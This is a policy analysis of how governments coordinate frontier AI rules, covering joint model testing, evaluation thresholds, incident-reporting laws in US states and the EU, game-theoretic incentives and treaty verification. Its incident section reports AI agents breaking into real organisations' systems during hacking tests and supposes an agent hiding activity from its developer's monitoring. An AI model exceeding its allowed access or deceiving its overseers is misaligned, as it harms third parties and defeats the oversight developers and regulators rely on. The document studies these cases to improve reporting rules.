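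A wider network of institutes, founded in November 2024, has run joint exercises to compare methods. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot test of Meta's Llama 3.1, covering academic knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. In early 2025 Singapore led an exercise in which institutes tested two freely downloadable models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including French and Telugu. The prompts covered five kinds of harm, including violent crime and breaches of privacy. AI systems graded the answers, and the institutes checked those grades against human reviewers' judgments. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the reliability of the AI grading also varied by language.

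The network's next exercise, in mid-2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than just answer questions. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity. The participants concentrated on problems of method rather than on the models' scores, because testing agents was so new.

These exercises have been useful mainly for finding out how easily results change. Testers learned, for example, that an automated grader misjudges Telugu, and it is better to find such errors in an exercise than in a court case. None of the exercises has produced a pass mark that governments could put into law.

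### One threshold or several

The best argument for a common threshold is that developers currently assess their own models. If every company picks its own test and score, the public cannot compare them, and a company under commercial pressure has a reason to set its top tier slightly above its next model's score. A common threshold would also save money, since one good test could serve a dozen regulators, most of which could never build their own Zero Energy.

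However, a shared threshold would probably have been wrong by now. Henry de Zoete, the British institute's chief executive, wrote of Zero Energy, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." If governments had agreed in the spring to act when a model solved the institute's earlier, weaker network, by December that test could no longer have shown whether a model could beat a careful company or only a careless one. And if they had all used the same flawed test, none would have had a different result to make them suspect the flaw. Irregular's Elite challenges, which GPT-6 Astra failed, are a useful check on the impression that Zero Energy gives.

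Waiting for the science to mature is also risky. In the AI Security Institute's tests, the best freely downloadable models trailed the frontier by 6 to 10 months in 2025, and the institute later found narrower gaps. It does not claim that these models will match the latest jumps in hacking ability. If they do, governments may have less than a year after a worrying result before anyone can download a similar model and remove its safeguards.

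A partial match looks more promising than either extreme. Governments could agree on definitions of a few capabilities and on what an evaluator must disclose about a test: the number of attempts, the budget, the tools, and whether the safeguards were on. They could also agree that if any recognised institute found one of these capabilities in a model, the developer would have to explain in writing to every participating government how it was responding. Institutes could still use different tests and replace them when models beat them.

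One faulty test could trigger duties in every participating jurisdiction, which is a reason to keep the automatic consequence modest. If the finding is mistaken, a developer required to write an explanation loses a few days' work, whereas an automatic ban on release could do it far more harm. After a result like December's, which involved a setup error, governments could demand the explanation at once and have a second institute repeat the test before considering anything stronger.

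## Reporting AI incidents to several governments

In the summer of 2026, AI models broke into the systems of real organisations. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Days later, Anthropic said its models had entered three other organisations' systems during testing (Fortune, 2026), and by September it had disclosed a fourth case. Anthropic's models had been doing hacking exercises with instructions that described the targets as simulated, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Meta had a similar incident.

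A developer in this position might have to report to an agency in California and to the EU's AI Office in Brussels. From January 2027, New York and Illinois will have reporting rules too. Whether the developer must report to any of them depends mainly on how each law defines an incident.

### Six sets of rules

The three state laws define a "critical safety incident" in the same words. The EU uses the term "serious incident" and has two separate duties to report one. Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk and requires a report "without undue delay", according to the copy on SpringLex (2024). The EU Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for these reports. Article 73 contains the other duty, which applies to high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools.

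South Korea has no comparable duty. Its AI Basic Act requires developers above the compute threshold to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and to send the science ministry the results of their safety work. According to Andrew Eichen, they must send further material within a month of discovering a new risk. This is the closest requirement to incident reporting.

California's rules in the table come from AGORA's copy of SB 53. New York's and Illinois's rules come from the texts published by the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly. The EU rows are based on the Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), and the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025).

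| | What counts | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Theft of or tampering with model weights that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; deception of the developer that materially raises catastrophic risk | Discovering the incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | Exempt from public records law |
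| New York, from 2027 | Same as California | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning enough for a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours as in California | New office in the Department of Financial Services; 24-hour report as in California | Exempt from public records law |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Same as California | Learning enough for a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours as in California | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general; 24-hour report as in California | Exempt from freedom of information law |
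| EU Code of Practice | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment; serious cybersecurity breach | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | AI Act's confidentiality rules |
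| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Same as the Code, without the cybersecurity item; high-risk systems only | Becoming aware of the incident | 2 days for infrastructure or an infringement across several member states, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | AI Act's confidentiality rules |
| South Korea | No definition of a reportable incident | Discovering a new risk | One month, for further material | Ministry of Science and ICT | No special rule for incident reports |

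Providers probably have little to report under Article 73 before December 2027. The EU's 2026 amendment postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 73 is in a later chapter, but the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

### One break-in under each rule

Suppose a developer tests an agent's hacking skills on a simulated network. Because of a configuration error, the agent reaches the internet, breaks into a real company's server and reads some files. Nobody is hurt, and the company spends $200,000 on repairs. The developer has signed the EU Code and is large enough to have full duties in all three states, and its model is above every compute threshold.

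In California, the developer would probably not have to report the incident. SB 53 lists unsupervised cyberattacks as a possible cause of catastrophe, but this one is far below the law's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The developer arguably lost control of its model, but it must report loss of control or stolen weights only if someone dies or is injured.

The remaining ground for reporting is deception, which might apply if the agent hid its activity from the developer's monitoring. SB 53 exempts deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, but a test of hacking skill isn't designed to elicit deception of the developer. The deception would also have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Anthropic assessed its four cases and found reckless behaviour but no attempt at concealment. If that is right, SB 53, the only one of the three state laws then in force,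 probably did not require Anthropic to report them.

California might still learn of the break-in indirectly, through the developer's regular summaries of the risks from internal use. If the developer reassessed those risks after the break-in, and if testing counts as internal use, the next summary should include the result, though it need not describe the break-in itself.

New York and Illinois would reach the same answer because they copied the definition. New York's earlier text might have led to a different answer. The bill that the New York State Senate printed in 2025 counted autonomous behaviour by a frontier model as a "safety incident" if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. An agent that breaks into the wrong company's server might well qualify. The version passed that June required developers to disclose safety incidents within 72 hours, according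 to Willkie (2025).

In the EU, the developer should report to the AI Office within five days. The Code's deadlines expressly cover cyberattacks, even if the developer only suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model was responsible. The Code does not define how bad a breach must be to count as "serious", but an unsupervised agent's intrusion into a live company system would be hard to dismiss as minor.

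A lawyer could still contest this. Under the Code, the AI Act's definitions prevail over competing readings, and the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity. The break-in might qualify as serious harm to property or a breach of data protection rights. However, the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems would count interference with rights only if it is significant and large-scale, and a few files may not be enough. The developer's commitment under the Code is therefore clearer than its duty under the Act.

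The difference matters for companies outside the Code, such as Meta, which declined to sign it in 2025. An identical break-in by a Meta agent would fall only under Article 55, so Meta would have no five-day deadline and a better argument that it did not need to report at all.

The Code also covers a "near miss", which it defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. A near miss does not need its own report. But if it materially undermines the developer's case that the model's risks are acceptable, the developer must update the model's risk report and give the AI Office access to it within five business days of confirming the update. So the AI Office should hear about an important break-in even if the developer successfully argues that it was not a serious incident.

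Article 73 would not apply, because an agent taking a hacking test is not a high-risk system. In South Korea, the developer would have to send the ministry further material only if the break-in had revealed a new risk.

### Why the definition matters more than the deadline

Now suppose the agent did deceive its developer, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, so that all three states and the EU Code required a report. The developer establishes all the facts at 9 am on Monday 1 March 2027. It must report to New York and Illinois by 9 am on Thursday, to Brussels by Saturday 6 March, and to California by 16 March. It can prepare one account by Thursday and send it to all four.

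A developer can meet every deadline by working to the shortest, so different deadlines are a small problem for it. Governments have a bigger problem when their definitions differ. In the original case, the EU gets a report in five days, but California gets none, whatever its deadline, because the incident falls outside California's definition. The developer could tell California voluntarily, but its lawyers might advise against it.

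New York's legislators won most of what they wanted on timing. Governor Hochul's draft used California's deadline and required a report only when an incident had definitely occurred, according to Route Fifty. But legislators lost the broader definition, which would have mattered more in the 2026 cases.

What starts the clock can also matter. If engineers see suspicious traffic on Monday and confirm a break-in the following Monday, New York's 72 hours may have run out before California's 15 days have begun. A long deadline is dangerous while an attack is still spreading. California's 24-hour rule applies only to risks of death or serious physical injury, so a developer could wait 15 days to report an incident that threatened only property.

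### What the European Commission asked

OpenAI and Anthropic told EU officials about their incidents, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026). On 31 July the Commission said it was in talks with both companies (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Two days later it gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Code does not require developers to publish incident reports, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies filed formal reports or simply contacted officials.

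The Commission used its new powers within weeks. It sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September and linked them to the summer's incidents.

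In the autumn it went back to OpenAI and Anthropic with more specific questions. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises them from reporting by the news site Rapporteur. The Commission wanted to know:

- how many incidents there had been;
- where the EU was affected;
- how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response;
- what lay behind reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

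The Commission could have counted the incidents itself if the companies had reported every one in full, so it may have asked for the number to check its records or to learn about incidents that the companies had decided were not serious. A regulator that can ask questions depends less on the definition of an incident. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to review the reports it receives, but does not expressly let the office demand more information.

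The advocacy groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain think the Commission should go further. In an open letter described by Uuk, they argue that the EU needs to be able to verify developers' own declarations, because the most demanding duties rely on them. They want the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the Office of Emergency Services to produce its first annual report on incidents by 1 January 2027. The report will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. Even if every developer obeyed the law, it could show no incidents for a year in which models broke into several organisations.

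### The OECD's common form

The OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. It has 29 fields. Seven are mandatory and cover basic facts, such as what happened and when. The optional fields include the economic sector, the people affected, the training data and the system's level of autonomy. A government can adopt the framework and still decide who must report incidents and when.

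The OECD framework is voluntary. The OECD developed it alongside its own AI incidents monitor, which gathers cases mainly from news reports. The EU is the clearest example of a government trying to follow the framework. In its draft guidance on Article 73 of the AI Act, the Commission says that the Act's incident monitoring "seeks to align with the OECD framework wherever possible". This stated aim is evidence of regulatory synchronisation, though only for high-risk systems and only in a draft. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft in August 2026.

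The guidance expressly excludes general-purpose models. Neither the Code's commitment on incident reporting nor the reporting sections of the three state laws mention the OECD framework. The framework therefore has the least influence on reports about the most capable models.

The OECD and the EU also have similar definitions. The OECD's "serious AI incident" covers nearly the same harms as the AI Act's "serious incident", but adds serious breaches of labour and intellectual property law and serious harm to communities. The OECD also defines an "AI incident", which is an event that causes actual harm, serious or not, and an "AI hazard", which is an event that could have caused harm. The break-in in the example would be an incident if it damaged the company's property, and a hazard if it did not. The American definition has nothing as broad as a hazard, since it covers an event that has not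 yet hurt anyone only if the model deceived its developer.

### What financial regulators standardised

Banks have a similar problem when a computer failure or cyberattack affects them in several countries. In April 2025, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, published a common format for banks' incident reports, called the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE).

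FIRE standardises the items in a report and how computers should store them, but not which incidents firms must report or how quickly. Suppose one regulator requires a report within a day for any outage longer than two hours, and another requires one within three days, but only for outages that affect at least 100,000 customers. A bank with a four-hour outage affecting 20,000 customers reports only to the first. If the outage affects 200,000 customers, the bank reports to both and can reuse the same answers.

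Adoption is at an early stage. Regulators can use all of the format, part of it or none. British regulators drew on a draft of it when they proposed new incident rules in December 2024. The EU had already written its own templates under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, its law on technology failures in finance. A&O Shearman notes that financial firms must use these templates for major incidents, and that AI incidents trigger additional AI Act reporting only if they involve fundamental rights. A common format is easier to introduce before each regulator has built its own system, so AI regulators have a reason to agree on one soon.

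FIRE would not have closed the gap in the break-in example, because sharing a form with Brussels makes no difference if California does not require a report. But a common form makes reports easier to compare, and it would save work once several governments require them.

### What a common form would need in law

Governments can match their forms without passing new laws. All three state laws already require the same four items: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The agencies design the forms and could add optional questions.

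The EU asks for much more. On 4 November 2025, the Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose models. The template follows the Code's list of required information, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The initial report must cover the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the developer's response. An analysis of the root cause can come later. The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

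A shared form could put the common facts first, followed by a line for each jurisdiction where the developer explains why the incident qualifies there. The state agencies could accept the first part of the EU's template almost unchanged, if they were willing to receive more than their laws require. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a separate draft template for high-risk systems, so the EU might first have to align its own templates.

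### What a common definition would need

A common definition is harder to achieve, because legislatures wrote the current ones and would have to approve any change. The EU's definition is in the AI Act, which only the European Parliament and the Council can amend.

The Code set deadlines for reporting cyberattacks without an amendment to the Act, but they bind only signatories. New York's office may also be able to require reports of other events through its rule-making power. A developer could argue in court that the office was rewriting the statute's definition by regulation, and the outcome is hard to predict.

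The states could add to their list any case in which a frontier model gains access to someone else's computer system without permission, whether or not anyone is hurt. This would cover the 2026 break-ins. The states would not have to adopt the whole European definition, which would require developers to report every breach of European fundamental rights law to California. Singer and colleagues argue more generally that California needs to ensure that developers report enough information about serious incidents.

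### What sharing reports would need

Sharing, in which a government passes on the reports it receives, needs the most legal preparation. The sender must have the power to share the reports, and the recipient must be able to keep them secret.

California and Illinois let officials send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Neither law mentions other states or foreign governments. New York's law is worded more broadly and lets its office send reports to "other governmental entities", which might include Illinois or even the EU. New York exempts shared reports from its own public records law, but it cannot exempt them from other governments' laws. If New York sent a report to another state, a journalist there could request it under that state's law.

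The AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed an arrangement guaranteeing adequate protection. The arrangement need not be a treaty, but both sides must agree to it, so it goes beyond the unilateral matching described so far.

A government can avoid much of this difficulty by getting the report directly from the developer. New York's equivalence clause already works this way for federal reports. A legislature could extend this approach to any incident report a developer files with a foreign regulator about a model available in the state. California would then receive a copy of the break-in report sent to Brussels, even though the break-in falls outside the state's own definition of an incident, and neither government would need the other's permission. However, California would depend on the EU's definition and would stop receiving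 such reports if the EU narrowed it. The copies would also need the same exemption from public records law as reports filed under SB 53.

### Trade secrets and national security

Developers worry that incident reports will reveal how their models work. The secrecy rules in the table address much of this concern, and a short statement of what happened need not include a model's architecture or training methods. However, the risk of a leak grows with each agency that receives a report, even if they all have good security.

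National security is a stronger reason for limiting what governments share. A full account of how an agent broke into a network could help someone else do the same, especially if the victim has not yet fixed the flaw. American officials might also object to a company describing such a flaw to a foreign regulator. California and Illinois require officials to "strongly consider" security and trade secrets before they pass a report on, while New York leaves this to its office's discretion.

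A shared form could address most of these concerns by leaving out technical details. Other governments need to know quickly which model broke into a company, whether the attack has stopped, and whether similar models might do the same. They rarely need the technical details, which the developer can give to the victim and to one cybersecurity agency.

### Legal exposure

A developer that reports a break-in describes conduct for which the victim might sue it, and the report is more likely to become evidence as more governments receive it. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission holds that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The law firm compares this with the EU's rules on data breaches, under which a notification does not automatically lead to a penalty. Doubts remain about whether the principle will hold in practice.

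The state laws give developers less reassurance. New York's law does not let private individuals sue over violations of it, but they keep their rights under other laws. Legislators could copy the 2022 federal law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure firms, which stops courts from accepting a required report as evidence. A victim could still prove the same facts with server logs or witnesses. This seems fair, because the developer loses little by reporting and the victim keeps its claim.

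Reporting an incident should not protect a developer from all liability, because a careless developer could then file a report and leave the victim to pay for the damage.

### Too many trivial reports

A definition that covers every malfunction would overwhelm regulators with reports. The Commission's draft guidance lists misclassifications and temporary downtime as examples of incidents or malfunctions, and a large AI provider may have many of these every day. The guidance justifies covering only serious incidents as a way to filter out reports that require no action. This is a good argument for high-risk systems, which may have thousands of providers.

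It is weaker for frontier models, because so few companies make them. Even if each of the roughly 30 companies that the Commission questioned filed a report every month, the Commission would receive about 360 a year. Fortune reports that the AI Office is adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, so each new employee would have fewer than ten reports a year to read.

Developers could also report minor cases together. The Code already lets them combine similar serious incidents that occur within the reporting period, as long as they meet the deadline for the earliest one. States could allow the same for failed break-in attempts and require a separate report only when a model gets into a real system. A regulator might then receive a few unimportant reports, but under the states' present definitions it is more likely to receive no report of an important incident.

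## What makes governments match rules, and when that can replace a treaty

Governments have matched some rules within months and failed for years to match others that looked just as useful. Political scientists and lawyers have studied why since at least the 1990s, mostly in finance and consumer products. Their explanations help show which AI rules governments could match without a treaty and which would probably need one.

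### The cases compared

The table leaves out the delays in the EU's high-risk rules, South Korea's fines and Colorado's AI Act, because their causes were mainly domestic.

| What governments matched | Who moved first | Main driver | Effect on protection | Has it lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of US states' frontier AI laws | California | Political cover, then companies' costs | Rose compared with no law; fell compared with New York's own bill | Yes, though New York and Illinois start in 2027 |
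| Definition of an AI system | OECD and EU, at about the same time | Borrowed expertise | No direct effect | Mostly |
| AI management standard (EU declined to match) | ISO and IEC | Borrowed expertise | A match would probably have lowered it | No match |
| Absence of a US frontier law, in Britain (unproven) | United States | Fear of losing investment and access to models | Delayed | Britain still has no bill |
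| Date of faster share settlement | North America; the EU's regulator proposed Europe's date | Companies' costs | Should rise slightly | Yes, so far |
| Timing, then content, of trading-book capital rules | United States, by delaying | Fear of losing business | Delayed, then weakened | No, the dates kept moving |
| Global minimum tax | EU, South Korea and Japan | Revenue lost by staying out | Rose | Partly, since American groups won an exemption |
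| Compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations | United States, in 2023 | Borrowed expertise | Rose where a new law used it | Yes, longer than the original order |
| Form for AI incident reports | OECD | Companies' costs | Little effect so far | Still a draft in the EU |

Fear of losing business or investment was the main driver in both cases where matching delayed protection. The minimum tax grew out of a similar fear, but in that case governments attached a cost to staying out. Nine cases are too few to prove a pattern, and identifying some of the drivers took judgment. Governor Hochul, for instance, had both political cover from California and pressure from AI companies.

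### Simmons on when copying pays

*The International Politics of Harmonization* (2001), an article by the political scientist Beth Simmons, offers an explanation of why governments match each other's financial rules. In her account, a leading regulator, usually the American one, has a market so large that it can change its rules without waiting for other countries. What happens next depends on whether those countries gain by copying the new rule, and whether their failure to copy it harms the leader.

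The cases fit into the scheme roughly as follows.

| | Failure to copy does the leader little harm | Failure to copy harms the leader |
|---|---|---|
| **Others gain by copying** | The rule spreads without pressure: state frontier laws, the OECD definition, the compute threshold | The rule spreads largely by itself, and international bodies help with the details: share settlement, incident forms |
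| **Others gain by staying different** | Little matching: the AI management standard in Europe | The leader has to apply pressure: the minimum tax, trading-book capital |

Simmons's example of the bottom right cell is money laundering. A country can attract deposits by asking no questions about them, and criminals can then move the money into American banks. The United States and its allies therefore had to press other countries to adopt their rules, partly by threatening them.

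Simmons put bank capital in the cell above. Investors and other banks prefer to deal with a bank that has plenty of capital, so a country that ignored the standard would handicap its own banks. That argument explains the first Basel standards in 1988 but not the trading-book rules, where European officials worried much more about the cost of capital than about looking unsafe. The scheme also assumes that the largest market leads, but on trading-book capital the United States held back, and the EU and Britain waited for it. Britain's frontier AI bill is similarly hard to place because ministers had no American rule to copy or reject.

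Safety rules for frontier AI would fall in different rows of the table. A duty to publish a safety framework is easy to copy once developers publish one for California, so it belongs in the top row. A duty to hold back a dangerous model places a heavy burden on the country whose developer must obey it, while other countries share the benefit. It therefore belongs in the bottom right cell, next to the minimum tax.

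A rule can also move to a different row when the incentive to copy it changes. New York gained little by copying California until companies had to comply with California's law anyway, and low-tax countries gained nothing from the minimum tax until other countries could collect the tax instead. The scheme is therefore more useful for working out what would give governments a reason to copy a rule than for predicting which rules will spread.

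### Large markets and the Brussels effect

Daniel Drezner, another political scientist, argued in *All Politics Is Global* (2007) that the governments with the largest home markets, by which he meant the United States and the EU, decide whether coordination succeeds. Foreign companies adapt to the rules in those markets so they can sell there, and their own governments tend to follow. When the United States and the EU agree, they can spread a common standard almost everywhere, even over other countries' objections. Otherwise, each may recruit allies for a rival standard, or governments may sign an agreement that none of them enforces.

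The minimum tax fits this pattern well, because it advanced while the US and the EU agreed and weakened when the US reversed its position. For frontier AI, the large powers would have to include China, which has a large market and developers close behind the American ones.

The law professor Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect" in 2012 and expanded the argument in a 2020 book. A company that must meet a strict EU rule to sell in Europe may find it cheaper to meet the rule everywhere, which Bradford calls the de facto effect. Having paid to comply, the company may then ask its own government to impose the rule on its domestic competitors. This can lead to the de jure effect, where foreign legislators copy the EU's law.

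Bradford sets five conditions for EU rules to spread abroad. The EU needs a large market, capable regulators and the will to set strict rules. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily leave, such as consumers, and companies must find it costly to make separate versions of a product for different markets. Capital rules for banks' trading books fail the fourth condition, that the target cannot easily leave, because a bank can book a trade in New York.

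Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied this idea to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), while the AI Act was still a draft. They thought both effects were likely for parts of the Act, and that the de facto effect was especially likely for high-risk systems sold by large American technology companies.

The EU has since postponed the duties for those systems to December 2027, so nobody can yet test the main prediction. The de jure effect looks weaker than expected. Colorado dropped the central duties of its own law on high-risk systems before they took effect, and South Korea matched the American compute threshold instead of the EU's.

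There is more evidence that the EU influences companies directly. American developers have signed its Code of Practice, and the Commission has questioned companies on three continents about safety. OpenAI asked California to accept the Code. This resembles the lobbying Bradford describes, but OpenAI wanted the EU's rules to replace the state's requirements, rather than to burden its competitors.

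How far this goes probably depends on Bradford's last condition. A developer usually trains one model for the whole world, so a safeguard it builds in during training protects people everywhere. But the developer can file an incident report only in Brussels, or release a product six months later in Europe than elsewhere. The EU can therefore influence how foreign companies build models even if their governments don't copy its rules, but Californian officials won't learn about an accident from a report filed only in Brussels.

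### The incentives in numbers

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, helps show how settlement dates differ from capital rules. In these examples, a higher number means a better result for a government. The numbers are invented, so only the reasoning applies to real cases.

Suppose two governments are choosing a date for faster settlement. Each gets a payoff of 3 if they choose the same date and 1 if they don't. Once both have announced October, a government that changes its date alone drops from 3 to 1, so both have a reason to keep to October without having to trust the other's goodwill.

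Even a government that is unsure what the other will do should usually keep to October. Suppose it thinks the other will keep to October with probability *p* and otherwise move to the following March. Keeping to October is then worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, while moving to March is worth 3 − 2*p*. October is better whenever *p* is more than one half, so joint announcements and shared testing plans help by making each government more confident that the other will keep to October.

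Competition over strictness works differently. The table shows what one government gets from each choice, and the other government faces the same numbers.

| | Other is strict | Other is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict** | 3 | 0 |
| **Lax** | 4 | 1 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each government gets 1 more by being lax, whatever the other does. Both therefore choose to be lax and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both were strict.

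Governments deal with each other repeatedly, which can give them a reason to stay strict. Suppose each stays strict as long as the other does, but becomes lax for good if it catches the other cheating. Whether both stay strict then depends on how much they care about the future. Economists measure this with a discount factor, δ, which is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. If δ is 0.5, a payoff of 3 in the next round is worth 1.5 now.

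- Staying strict for ever is worth 3 ÷ (1 − δ).
- Cheating is worth 4 in the first round and 1 in every later round, or 4 + δ ÷ (1 − δ).

Staying strict is at least as good if 3 ≥ 4(1 − δ) + δ, or δ ≥ 1/3. Even a quite impatient government could therefore keep its word.

Now suppose that cheating goes unseen for four rounds, so the cheat gets 4 in each of them before the other side retaliates. The condition becomes 3 ≥ 4(1 − δ<sup>4</sup>) + δ<sup>4</sup>, or δ<sup>4</sup> ≥ 1/3, so δ must be at least about 0.76. A government with a discount factor of 0.5 would get 6 in total from staying strict. It would stay strict if the other side noticed cheating after one round, because cheating would then bring only 5, but it would cheat if it could hide the cheating for four rounds and get about 7.6.

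This matters for AI because a government can read another's statutes but may not be able to tell whether the other enforces them or permits a secret training run. The gain from cheating may also be larger where an AI lead brings military advantage. If the only lax side got 5 instead of 4, δ would have to be at least 0.5 when cheating was visible and 0.84 when it stayed hidden for four rounds.

Permanent retaliation is also a harsh assumption. A government that abandoned its safety rules forever to punish a rival would endanger its own citizens too, and the rival might doubt that it would follow through.

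Now suppose the strict government takes 2 from the lax one whenever their rules differ, much as countries can collect the tax that a low-tax country does not collect.

| | Other is strict | Other is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict** | 3 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| **Lax** | 4 − 2 = 2 | 1 |

Each government now does better by being strict whatever the other does, getting 3 instead of 2 or 2 instead of 1. Neither government has to trust the other or expect to deal with it again. Any transfer larger than 1 would have the same result.

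This works only if the strict side receives the 2. If the lax side lost 2 but the strict side gained nothing, the lax side would end up with 2 and the strict side would still get 0. Each government would then want to be strict if the other was strict and lax if the other was lax, so two governments that started out lax could stay lax. Banning a foreign AI model is closer to this case, because the country that imposes the ban collects nothing.

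### Laws that wait for other laws

A legislature can avoid being the only strict one by passing a law that takes effect only after enough others have passed something similar. Connecticut did this in 2013 with a law requiring labels on genetically engineered food. Four other states had to enact comparable laws, including at least one bordering Connecticut, and the north-eastern states among them needed a combined population of more than 20 million.

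Connecticut's conditions addressed two risks of acting alone. Food companies might refuse to print separate labels for one small state, but they could hardly ignore a group of states with 20 million people. A neighbouring state with the same rule would also make it harder for shoppers to avoid labelled food by driving across the border.

Connecticut's law never took effect. Only Maine and Vermont followed, with a combined population of about 2 million and no border with Connecticut. Maine's law was also conditional, but Vermont's was not and took effect on 1 July 2016. Several large food companies, including General Mills, decided to label their products across the country instead of packaging separately for Vermont. Before the end of that month, Congress overrode the state laws with a national standard that lets companies put the information behind a scannable code. Vermont, with about 600,000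 people, acted unconditionally and had more influence than Connecticut, a larger state that waited for others, though the national standard was weaker than Vermont's law.

In the strictness game, a government that passes a conditional law gets 3 if the other does the same and 1 if it doesn't, so it never gets 0. Staying lax earns a higher payoff only if the other government has passed an unconditional law, because the lax government then gets 4.

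A law that takes effect only once other countries pass equivalent laws makes little sense for reporting AI incidents, because a government benefits from the reports even if it acts alone. It would suit a costly duty, such as holding back any model that crosses an agreed evaluation threshold. The condition should depend on countries that host frontier developers, because matching laws in twenty countries without any would not protect a twenty-first country's developers from competition. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, could enter into force only after at least 11 ratifications by parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of those chemicals. An AI law could similarly take effect only once the countries hosting two-thirds of frontier developers had passed equivalent laws.

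That condition would in practice give the United States a veto, since so many of the developers are American. Someone would also have to decide whether a foreign law was equivalent. If every law waited for the others to take effect, none ever would, so each should require only that the others have been enacted. A fallback date, like the ones the European Commission proposed for its high-risk rules, would stop one country from blocking the rest indefinitely. Without one, politicians could take credit for a safety law that they never expected to take effect.

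### What only a treaty could do

Verification is the clearest reason for a treaty. New York could copy California's law without its permission, but a government cannot send inspectors to a data centre in another country unless that country agrees. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would harmonise national rules and monitor compliance. Under this proposal, countries without certified rules could not import the most advanced chips. Auditors could receive anonymous reports on how data centres use their chips, or send a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for an undeclared training run.

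Belfield thinks such controls could work because so few companies supply the industry. Each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies. The plan depends on frontier models still needing huge concentrations of chips, and Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms or training spread across many sites would weaken it.

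Limits on development would need a treaty even more. A country that capped its own training runs while a rival carried on would get the 0 in the table, and the rival could hide its cheating. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a cap on training computation agreed by the NATO countries and China. It recommends a fixed first period, after which a new organisation would specify when developers could safely go further. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so the others would have time to react before a newcomer caught up.

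A treaty also offers modest protection from repeal. Under the Vienna Convention, which governs treaties, a country generally cannot leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause unless the parties intended to allow it. But most arms-control treaties have such a clause, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice. Finke expects the main penalty for breaking an AI agreement to be damage to a country's reputation. New York took less than three months to introduce and sign its replacement for the RAISE Act, so four months' notice would not be much longer than a legislature needs, but it would warn other governments of the change.

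### China's position

None of the matched AI rules binds the Chinese government, and American developers' closest rivals are Chinese. Finke puts the gap between the two countries' models at around seven months. American and European officials who want assurance about training runs inside China will have to negotiate for it.

China supports international rules in principle, and in 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) says China is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that China called for shared global governance at a Security Council meeting in September 2026, while the United States rejected international controls. China risks little by supporting UN oversight while Washington is blocking it,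 so these statements are weak evidence that Beijing would let inspectors into its data centres.

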